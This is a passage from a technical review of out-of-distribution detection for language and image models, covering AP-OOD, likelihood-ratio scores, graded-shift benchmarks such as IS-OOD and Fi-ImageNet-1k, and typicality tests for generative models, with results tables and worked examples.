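2. It averages these numbers, giving higher ones more weight: $a_{js}=e^{\beta w_j^\top z_s}/\sum_{s'}e^{\beta w_j^\top z_{s'}}$.
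3. It computes the same weighted average over the tokens of all training texts together, which gives a reference value $\mu_j$.
4. It squares the difference between the two averages and adds up the results over the heads:

$$d^2=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\sum_s a_{js}\,w_j^\top z_s-\mu_j\right)^2$$

Training adjusts the queries to make $d^2$ small for ID texts. A second term in the training objective rewards long query vectors, because otherwise all the queries could shrink to zero, making every distance zero.

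The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weighting favors larger values. If a head's values for four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the result is 1 with $\beta=0$ (the plain average), 2.8 with $\beta=0.5$ and almost 4 with $\beta=2$. With $\beta=0$ and as many heads as the representation has dimensions, the method can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

In the two-token example, a query of (1, 1) gives 2 and −2 for the ID tokens and 0 for both OOD tokens. With $\beta=1$, the weighted average is 1.93 for ID texts and 0 for OOD texts, so $d^2$ is about 0 for ID texts and 3.7 for OOD texts.

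Hofmann and colleagues repeated Ren and colleagues' summarisation and translation tests with most of the same datasets. They compared AP-OOD with perplexity and with three scores based on averaged tokens: the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, and Deep SVDD, which learns to map ID data into a small sphere. The table gives percentages averaged over the OOD sets. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID texts. Perplexity always uses the output, while the other scores use input tokens for summarisation and output tokens for translation.

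| Score | Summarisation, AUROC | Summarisation, FPR95 | Translation, AUROC | Translation, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.75 | 63.21 | 72.25 | 77.08 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.44 | 39.69 | 71.46 | 84.28 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.38 | 60.56 | 74.39 | 81.10 |
| Deep SVDD | 91.60 | 27.84 | 69.22 | 85.74 |
| AP-OOD | 98.91 | 4.67 | 77.38 | 70.37 |

AP-OOD has a large lead on summarisation, but on translation it still accepts 70% of OOD texts. Perplexity has the lowest FPR95 of the other scores on translation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this ranking to the fact that a source sentence has few acceptable translations, so low probabilities are less often due to a choice between equally good wordings.

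That explanation doesn't account for how differently perplexity performed in the two studies. On texts about information technology, its AUROC was 34.3% for Ren and colleagues and 91.3% for Hofmann and colleagues. Both groups trained the same basic type of translation model on the same data, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Neither group tested whether training length caused the difference in AUROC.

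Hofmann and colleagues call their summarisation setting unsupervised because AP-OOD trains only on ID texts, but they chose $\beta$ and the numbers of heads and queries by testing on web texts as stand-in outliers. When they gave the methods 10,000 web texts to train on, most of AP-OOD's lead disappeared, with the simple classifier reaching an AUROC of 99.74% and AP-OOD 99.94%.

Varying $\beta$ while keeping the rest of the detector fixed gives better evidence about pooling. These are the average AUROCs for summarisation:

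| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 84.11 | 98.96 | 98.74 | 97.43 | 95.28 |
| Output tokens | 84.65 | 94.10 | 95.59 | 95.11 | 95.19 |

Plain averaging is worst by more than 9 points in both rows. Moving towards the maximum also worsens results by a few points on input tokens but makes little difference on output tokens.

Summing over the heads also beat using only the most unusual head, with an AUROC of 98.74% versus 97.74% on input tokens and 95.59% versus 92.05% on output tokens. Hofmann and colleagues inspected one OOD output from each dataset and found it hard to trace its novelty to one or a few tokens. AP-OOD's gain over averaging therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from finding isolated strange words.

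For a batch of 32 texts, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5. The part of the model that reads the input took 28 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. Rejecting a text before generation therefore saves far more time than the detector uses.

### Larger pretrained models

Better token representations might reduce the need for elaborate detectors. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reported near-perfect detection of texts from other domains using distances between representations from a pretrained language model, without fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, May 2026) tested how such detection changes with model size.

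Two detectors were fitted to representations of unlabelled ID examples from frozen pretrained models. One measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the average of all ID examples. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model to remove noise from the representations, then uses it to estimate how steeply the density of ID data changes around an input and how sharply that density curves. It treats an input as novel if the ratio of the two estimates is unusual for ID data. For text, both detectors use the unweighted average of the token representations.

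The study covers 59 combinations of model and task, eight of which involve language. One language task, CLINC150, consists of requests to a virtual assistant, and the OOD requests match none of the assistant's known purposes. In the other, SST, film reviews are ID and texts from other collections are OOD. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for BERT, an early pretrained model, and for three sizes of the newer Qwen3.

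| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

On CLINC150, both ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis distance improved with model size. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance improved little, ReSCOPED caught up with it, and no Qwen3 model beat BERT. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve, though their evidence from language models comes from one model family on two tasks.

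Their image results show the same trend on a harder test. With ImageNet-200 as ID data and the OpenOOD near-OOD sets, detection performance rose from 70.7% on the smallest DINOv3 network to 88.7% on the largest for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 61.4% to 88.2% for ReSCOPED. The study always averages the tokens of a text, so it doesn't show whether larger models also reduce the benefit of other ways of pooling tokens.

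Barkley and colleagues also scored prompts while Qwen3 was still processing them, by averaging over the tokens processed so far. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds to the largest model's processing time. Scores based on the first few tokens were unstable. In their example, an ID request's score started above the threshold and fell below it as more words were processed, so a system that rejected prompts at the first high score would have wrongly rejected it.

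### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

The Neyman–Pearson lemma recommends the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, but the OOD density is unknown. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (not the group behind OpenOOD), use a pretrained language model as a stand-in for it, on the grounds that an OOD text will usually still be ordinary human language. The fine-tuned version of the same model supplies the ID density. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens:

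$$\log S(x)=\sum_t\Big[\log p_{\text{pre}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{fine}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. The score is high if fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than it did for ID texts.

Likelihood alone (the product of a text's token probabilities) depends heavily on length. Suppose an ID text has 400 tokens with an average log probability of −2 under the fine-tuned model and −2.5 under the pretrained one, while an OOD text has 20 tokens with averages of −4 and −3.5. The log likelihoods under the fine-tuned model are −800 and −80, so by this score the OOD text is far more familiar. The log ratios (pretrained minus fine-tuned log likelihood) are −200 and +10, which correctly rank the OOD text as more novel.

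The table gives AUROCs in per cent with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters in the version used here.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Requests with other purposes | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
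| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The ratio did worse than the likelihood on text-message spam. Zhang and colleagues point out that such spam often contains deliberate misspellings to evade filters, so it isn't the natural language the pretrained model is supposed to represent. On CLINC150, an earlier method that uses the labels of the 150 known purposes reached 98.2%. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 91.5%, no better than the smaller one.

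Short questions have too few tokens for the sum to work. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 13% when the OOD inputs were general yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and scored the answer too. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have one and answered 30. Of the four ratios they tried, only the ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC above 50% in every test, though it reached just 61% on the yes-or-no questions.

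### What OOD means for a model trained on the web

A classifier's training set defines what is ID. For a language model trained on much of the public web, few ordinary texts are unlike anything in its training data. Hofmann and colleagues define a text as OOD if its probability under the ID distribution is below a small constant, but acknowledge that this distribution is ambiguous for large language models. Developers often keep the training data private, and they train in several phases on different data.

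Most of these experiments avoid the problem by choosing a narrower reference. Ren and colleagues use the data for one task, such as BBC articles, Zhang and colleagues use the fine-tuning data, and Barkley and colleagues use unlabelled examples from the task. A question about nuclear power is therefore OOD for MetaMath but not for the Llama 2 model it was fine-tuned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the score to choose which of the two models should answer, so that an OOD input goes to a different model instead of being rejected.

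Hofmann and colleagues also ran one test that treated the whole Pile, a large and varied text collection, as ID. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile. The OOD sets were posts from 4chan and Twitter, company reports, articles about long COVID and clinical notes. AP-OOD averaged an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 77.6% for perplexity and 67.8% for the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

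Perplexity beat the distance here, the reverse of the summarisation result. Perplexity also measured something different from before, because the model wrote no output and the score used the probabilities of the input text. A single average and covariance may also poorly describe a collection as varied as the Pile. On the 4chan posts, AP-OOD had an AUROC of 88.0%, but the threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts still accepted 88.3% of the posts.

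## Benchmarks that grade how far an input has shifted

Computing an AUROC requires labeling every test input as ID or OOD. Someone has to decide how different an input must be to count as OOD, so a benchmark contains a threshold even when the detector's score is graded. Most image benchmarks count an image as OOD if its class isn't one of the training classes.

### The sorites argument

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that there is no natural place to draw the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does, and nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, a series of images can lead from a training photograph to an obviously new object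 in steps too small to matter individually. They conclude that a benchmark should measure how far each image has shifted and report a detector's performance at each distance.

Their examples come from benchmarks with ImageNet-1K as ID data:

- Two names can mean nearly the same thing. "African elephant" and "African bush elephant" can fall on opposite sides of the line.
- One name can include another, as "food" includes "corn".
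- A label can leave out part of the picture. A photograph labelled "athlete" counts as OOD even if the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is a training class.

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K gives such images a high MSP. The benchmark counts this as a detection failure, although the classifier may have recognised a class from its training data.

Of the three examples, only the elephants resemble a sorites case. "Food" is a broader category than "corn", and the T-shirt is a known object that a more complete label would mention. A defender of binary labels can therefore accept all three examples and ask for cleaner test sets. Borderline cases also don't rule out clear ones. A bicycle is OOD for a classifier of trucks, dogs and cats, even if it is hard to decide whether a van is.

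### Measuring meaning and appearance separately

Long and colleagues built a benchmark called Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD). It grades 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K, by semantic and covariate shift. Both shifts are measured with CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. Because images and texts can be compared in this way, the method can learn from edited sentences, which are easier to produce than edited images.

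1. It combines class names with descriptions of style or quality to make sentences such as "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a truck".
2. It learns a rotation of the CLIP vectors. After the rotation, the first half of a vector should change with the class and the second half with the style.
3. It applies the same rotation to images and measures the cosine distance from each half to the corresponding halves of the ImageNet-1K images. To avoid stray matches, it uses the tenth-nearest image.
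4. It divides each of the two distances into eight levels, which gives 64 subsets.

For the semantic half, the training loss on the three sentences above is

$$L_{\text{sem}} = d(\text{dog photo},\,\text{dog sketch}) - d(\text{dog photo},\,\text{truck photo}) + \alpha$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between the first halves of the vectors and $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. The loss is low when the two dogs are close together and the truck is far away. A matching loss for the second half brings the two photos together and pushes the sketch away.

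The split works well but not perfectly. CLIP classifies ImageNet-1K images with 70.1% accuracy using the whole vector, 67.5% using only the semantic half and 7.3% using only the covariate half. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some information about the class.

The two kinds of shift also tend to occur together. At the lowest semantic level, 91% of the images are in the two lowest covariate levels, while at the highest semantic level, 88% are in the five highest. Some of the 64 subsets contain so few images that Long and colleagues left them out.

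### How detection changes with distance

Long and colleagues ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They averaged each detector's AUROC at every level and fitted a straight line to the averages. The table gives each line's slope in AUROC points per level. The highest level is seven steps above the lowest, so a slope of 5 means a gain of 35 points. DICE keeps only the output weights that contribute most to the logits, and RankFeat removes the strongest single pattern from a layer's activations.

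| Detector | Semantic, photographs | Covariate, photographs | Semantic, generated images | Covariate, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
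| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

On photographs, MSP gains about 39 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. Most of the other detectors gain between 25 and 46 points, but GradNorm gains only 9 and RankFeat 6. Long and colleagues suggest that these two may respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

Long and colleagues describe the effect of covariate shift as small, but MSP's slope implies a loss of about 14 points over the eight levels. Photographs with a stranger appearance were harder to detect. They think this is because a moderate change of appearance interferes with the features that would reveal a new class.

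ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, so they also generated 320,000 images with a text-to-image model, using 51 styles such as stained glass and cut paper. On these images, a larger covariate shift helped five of the eight detectors. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved more per level of style shift than per level of class change. Long and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently extreme style looks OOD to a detector. A single scale of unfamiliarity would therefore be misleading, because a mild change of appearance can hide a new class, while an extreme one can trigger the detector on its own.

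Semantic slopes were lower on the generated images for most detectors, probably because the networks pick up traces of image generation even when the class is familiar. GradNorm's semantic slope, however, more than doubled and exceeded MSP's, so its apparent insensitivity to semantic shift holds only for the photographs.

### Does a rising curve show that novelty is graded?

The AUROC could rise with distance even if novelty were all or nothing. Suppose 80% of the images at the lowest level contain a training class and none at the highest level do. Suppose the detector scores the images with a training class like ordinary ID images, and detects truly novel images with an AUROC of 90% at every level. The AUROC would then rise from $0.8\times50+0.2\times90=58\%$ at the lowest level to 90% at the highest, entirely because images with a training class were mislabeled as OOD.

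Long and colleagues give evidence that labelling problems affect benchmark results. MSP's AUROC was 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the subsets with larger semantic shifts, which have fewer labelling problems. On those subsets, GradNorm also fell from third to sixth among the eight detectors and MSP rose from fifth to third, while ODIN and ASH stayed in the top two. The data can't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of larger shifts, because the subsets differ from the full dataset in both.

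### Is CLIP a fair judge of distance?

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee". They assume its training set was large enough to cover all the images in the benchmark, so that its vectors are accurate for both familiar and new classes. But an image whose CLIP vector is far from those of the familiar classes may not be far from them in the vectors of the classifier under test. CLIP learned from captions, while a ResNet-50 learned only to separate 1,000 classes. If that training never required the ResNet-50 to represent a fox's tail, its vectors for a fox and a dog may be similar while CLIP's are clearly different.

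Semantic level and MSP's AUROC agree on average (correlation 0.97), but they may still disagree on individual images, since most levels contain over a million images. The measure may also favour some detectors. IS-OOD defines shift as a distance to a near neighbour, and the nearest-neighbour detector had the steepest semantic slope.

*A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) grades difficulty separately for each classifier, using that classifier's confidence.

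1. They remove the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K, along with broader and narrower versions of them ("bear" when "brown bear" is a training class) and objects that usually appear alongside them ("pool table" when "pool ball" is one).
2. For each remaining class, they average the classifier's confidence over 150 images. A higher average means the class is harder to detect.
3. They sort the classes by this average and take 11 groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, from severity 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest).
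4. They measure the AUROC on 50 other images per class.

The benchmark tested 525 classifiers, with MSP as the main score. Detection got worse as severity rose for every classifier and was close to chance at severity 10. This is largely true by construction, because the score under test also sorted the classes into severity levels, so it doesn't show that novelty itself is graded.

Most OOD classes appeared at each severity level for at least one of the 525 classifiers, which suggests that difficulty depends on the network, though a few unusual classifiers could produce this result. Some classes were hard for nearly all the classifiers. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch, a training class, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

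ImageNet-O uses one network to define difficulty for all classifiers. Its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 mistook them for known classes with high confidence. All the other classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested did better on it than the ResNet-50.

Their results also cast doubt on using CLIP to measure small shifts. Averaged over all severity levels, the best CLIP model beat 96% of the other models, but at severity 10 it was below the median. Galil and colleagues suspect that names such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" are too similar as text. IS-OOD compares images with images, but it uses text to learn to separate meaning from appearance, so it may be least reliable close to the boundary.

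### Comparing models that take different tests

Galil and colleagues argue that comparing classifiers' AUROCs is valid at severity 10, even though each classifier is tested on its own hardest classes. Suppose model A does better on its hardest classes than model B does on B's. Model A does at least as well on any other group of classes as on its own hardest ones, so it must also beat B on B's hardest classes. A similar argument covers severity 0, but neither argument covers the levels in between.

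The argument holds only if the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose all ID images have a confidence above 0.1, 90% are above 0.6 and half are above 0.99. A class whose images all have a confidence of 0.6 has an AUROC of 90%. A class with half its images at 0.99 and half at 0.1 has a lower average confidence (0.545) but an AUROC of only 75%. The method would rate the second class as easier to detect, although it is harder. Sorting classes by AUROC on the 150 images would remove the problem, apart from sampling error.

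Classifiers rank similarly at nearby severity levels but less so at distant ones. The rank correlation was 0.99 between levels 4 and 5, 0.58 between levels 5 and 10, and 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. Galil and colleagues conclude that checking a few levels is usually enough to choose a model, but the best classifier for moderately difficult classes may not be the best for the hardest ones.

The choice of score depends on severity. For the classifier with the best detection, a vision transformer, replacing MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at severity 0 and 9% at severity 10. For some other classifiers, ODIN made detection worse as severity rose.

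Using agreement among several models is a compromise between one judge and one test per model. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for models that process both images and text. It rates an example as hard if all the models used for sorting flag it as OOD, and as simple if only some do.

### Sorting shifts by type

IS-OOD gives each image two numbers because a new class and a new style are different changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the same idea to the detector's output and argues that no single score can identify the type of shift.

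Part of the argument is a proof that data can shift without changing the distribution of energy scores. Suppose half of the training images with an energy of −9 are trucks and half are dogs. One new distribution could make two-thirds of them trucks, and another could make two-thirds of them dogs. If both keep the same number of images at every energy level, they produce the same energy scores as the training data, so no threshold on energy can distinguish the three distributions. The same construction works for any score that gives several different images the same value.

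The result shows that indistinguishable distributions exist, but not that fog and new classes are an example. The proof also doesn't depend on the score being a single number, so it applies equally to a list of scores if different images can produce the same list. Evidence for using more numbers therefore has to come from experiments.

DISC, the paper's method, uses a diffusion model trained on ID images. It adds noise to an image at several strengths, and the model removes it. At each strength, DISC compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, structure, texture and other measures. The results for all strengths form a list that describes the image.

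The experiments used five kinds of OOD input for each ID dataset. For CIFAR-10, these were adversarially altered images, mirrored images, images with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. A small network then learned from labelled examples to identify the type. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the AUROC for ordinary OOD detection and the accuracy of identifying the type, in per cent.

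| Method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, sorting | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 19.0 |
| Ten detectors' scores together | – | 70.8 | – | 33.7 |
| DISC | 82.6 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, a list of ten ordinary scores sorted the inputs almost as well as DISC, so nearly all the gain came from using more than one number. On ImageNet the ten scores did much worse, and DISC's measurements made a difference. DISC was slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance at ordinary detection on CIFAR-10, and it is slower because it cleans each image several times. The sorting network also needs labeled examples of every type. Without labels, clustering DISC's lists matched the true types 51.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on ImageNet.

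The choice of types affects what the AUROC measures. Most users would want the classifier to accept a mirrored truck, since it is still a truck, but in this experiment a detector gets a higher AUROC by flagging it.

### Test sets that contain known classes

If wrong labels cause much of the apparent gradation, cleaning the test sets should remove it. In 2023, Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Mueller and Matthias Hein, who created the NINCO set, sampled 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and removed every image that contained an ImageNet-1K object. This left only 153 of the 400 images of places and 208 of the 400 from SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD.

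In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on the full and cleaned versions with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The table gives the lowest FPR95 (here, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) and the detector that achieved it.

| OOD set | Images left of 400 | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% (ViM) | 0.5% (ViM) |
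| Textures | 288 | 21.2% (Mahalanobis++) | 9.7% (Mahalanobis++) |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% (NNGuide) | 9.2% (Mahalanobis++) |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% (ViM) | 24.0% (Energy) |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% (Mahalanobis) | 15.1% (Mahalanobis++) |
| IN1k-OOD | 235 | 48.2% (NAC) | 35.7% (NAC) |

Across all 11 sets, cleaning lowered the average error from 22.6% to 12.2%. A large part of the reported error therefore came from images that a detector had good reason to accept because they contained known objects. Error on the cleaned sets still ranges from 0.5% to 35.7%, so labelling errors don't explain all of the variation in difficulty.

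The best detector changed on 7 of the 11 sets by FPR95 and on 4 by AUROC. Several of these changes may be due to chance because the cleaned samples are small. The standard error on the 172 Species images, for example, is about 2.7 points.

The removed images also differ from ordinary ID images. A detector that scored the 48% of SSB-hard images containing a known object exactly like ordinary ID images could not exceed an AUROC of 76% on the full set, even if it separated the rest perfectly. The best detector reached 92.7%, so it must have scored most of those images as more novel than typical training photographs, perhaps because the known object is small or in the background. A photo of an athlete in a T-shirt, for example, shows a known class in an unfamiliar picture, and a yes-or-no label can't record both facts.

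Two later test sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, avoid contamination because their creators checked every image. William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD in 2023 from 31,802 ImageNet-21K images. With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 48.2% on the hardest unchecked set. Mahalanobis++ did best on NINCO, while the best detector on ImageNet-OOD was NECO, which measures how much of a representation lies in the main directions of the training data.

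### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Images imported from another collection may differ from the ID images in style or resolution, and a detector can exploit these differences. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided importing images by looking for errors in ImageNet-1K's own validation set. The ReImageNet project had recently relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two trained annotators independently judged each of the 2,597, with help from a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of the most similar classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements.

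The annotators judged 655 images to be OOD, including a tayra labelled as a weasel and a cloudy sky labelled as wool. They found a training class in 962 others and discarded the remaining 980, or 38%, as too ambiguous to label. The discarded images are the best evidence for the sorites argument, because the annotators could not place them on either side of the line even after this much checking. They also found a training class in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as belonging to no class.

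The resulting benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, is much harder than the others. The lowest FPR95 with EVA02-L was 65.0%, and no combination of 30 classifiers and 21 detectors got below 64.4%. Human checkers accepted these images under the wrong label when ImageNet was built, so they are unusually easy to confuse with known classes. More than half belong to a class closely related to the one they were originally labeled as.

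The table compares AUROCs on this set with published far-OOD results for a ResNet-50 on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, in per cent.

| Detector | OpenOOD far-OOD, ResNet-50 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2 | 71.8 | 74.4 |
| Energy | 89.5 | 71.5 | 68.9 |
| ReAct | 93.7 | 54.5 | 70.4 |
| NAC | 95.3 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 54.1 | 78.3 |
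| ViM | 92.7 | 71.4 | 81.9 |
| RMDS++ | 90.4 | 74.2 | 84.2 |

ReAct, NAC and nearest neighbours all beat MSP on far-OOD but fall almost to chance on Fi-ImageNet-1k with the ResNet-50. The two ResNet-50s were trained differently, which can also change the ranking, so the test images may not be the only cause. RMDS++ has the highest AUROC on both the ResNet-50 and EVA02-L, beating MSP by 2.4 and 9.8 points respectively. Rankings at the top are uncertain, because the standard error of FPR95 with 655 images is about 1.9 points and the two best detectors on each of the eight main networks differ by at most 2.8.

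Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that, like CLIP, match images with text. NegLabel, an existing method for such models, compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names. If $a_c$ is the exponentiated similarity to known class $c$ and $b_m$ the same for other name $m$, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_c a_c}{\sum_c a_c+\sum_m b_m}$$

A low value indicates an OOD image. This graded score can pool evidence over thousands of names, and its performance depended heavily on which names were in the list. Averaged over the eight models, FPR95 was 74.6% with general dictionary words, 58.6% with close relatives of each training class supplied by a language model, and 13.8% with the correct names of the OOD objects. A real detector wouldn't have the OOD objects' names, but the last result shows that the representations already separate most of these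 images from the known classes.

Which list did better also depended on how far the OOD set was from the training classes. On 13 other OOD sets, most of them further away, dictionary words did better, with an average FPR95 of 47.2% compared with 58.3% for the close relatives.

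## Judging a batch of inputs instead of one

A detector can pool evidence over many inputs as well as over many units. It then tests whether a group of images, rather than a single image, comes from the training distribution. Researchers became interested in batches partly because generative models unexpectedly failed on single images.

### High likelihood for the wrong images

A generative model learns the distribution of images without using labels. Some, such as Glow, compute the exact probability density $p(x)$ they assign to an image, called its likelihood. A low likelihood seems like an ideal sign of novelty because it estimates how rare an image is among ID inputs.

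Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for CIFAR-10's test images and for images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values in an image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | ID test images | OOD images |
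|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

CIFAR images have 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model made house numbers $2^{3300}$ times as likely as photographs like those it was trained on. Two other generative models, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

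For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the likelihood gap by the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. To see the effect of variance, suppose a model has learned that pixel values are normally distributed around grey with a standard deviation of 1. The average log density per value is $-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\sigma^2$ for images whose values have standard deviation $\sigma$ around the same grey. That is −1.42 for ID images, with $\sigma=1$, and −1.04 for flatter images with $\sigma=0.5$, so the flatter images have the higher average even though the model would almost never generate one.

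### Typical sets

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. But that sequence has a probability of only about $10^{-22}$, and the sequences that occur usually have around 60 heads. These belong to the typical set, the sequences whose log probability is close to the average.

The same happens in a normal distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 standard deviations away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjecture that house numbers lie in a region of high density outside the typical set. They therefore test whether a batch of $M$ images has the *usual* likelihood:

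$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M-\log p(x_m)-H\right|$$

$H$ is the model's entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples from the model. An unusually high likelihood raises $\hat\epsilon$ as much as an unusually low one.

1. The average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images serves as an estimate of $H$. (Using images sampled from the model usually worked worse.)
2. The method draws 50 random batches of $M$ held-out ID images and computes $\hat\epsilon$ for each.
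3. The 99th percentile of these values becomes the threshold for batches of that size.

Larger batches make OOD inputs easier to detect because their average log-likelihood varies less. If OOD images shift the log-likelihood by one standard deviation and the images are independent, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 6% of single OOD images, 12% of batches of two, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25.

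Measured detection rates often rise in much the same way. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. False alarm rates were between 0% and 5%.

| Model and training data | OOD images | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
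| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, clothing | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The PixelCNN row shows that a larger batch can't help if ID and OOD images have the same average likelihood. A Glow trained on faces had this problem with CIFAR images, whose average likelihood was closer to the estimated entropy than that of new faces. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images, probably because both datasets consist of small photographs with similar pixel statistics. Nalisnick and colleagues call this result unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have no classes in common.

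The three models also disagree about the same letters, so the result depends on the model as much as on the images.

### Typicality for a single image

With $M=1$, the test becomes a two-sided threshold on the likelihood. Entropy is an average, and individual ID images can lie far from it. Suppose half the ID images are cats, which the model treats as one kind, and half are dogs spread evenly over 100 breeds. The negative log-likelihood is 0.7 for a cat and 5.3 for a dog, and the entropy is 3.0. Every ID image is then 2.3 away from the entropy, while an OOD image that scores 3.0 matches it exactly. In a large mixed batch, the cats and dogs average out to 3.0, so the test works as intended.

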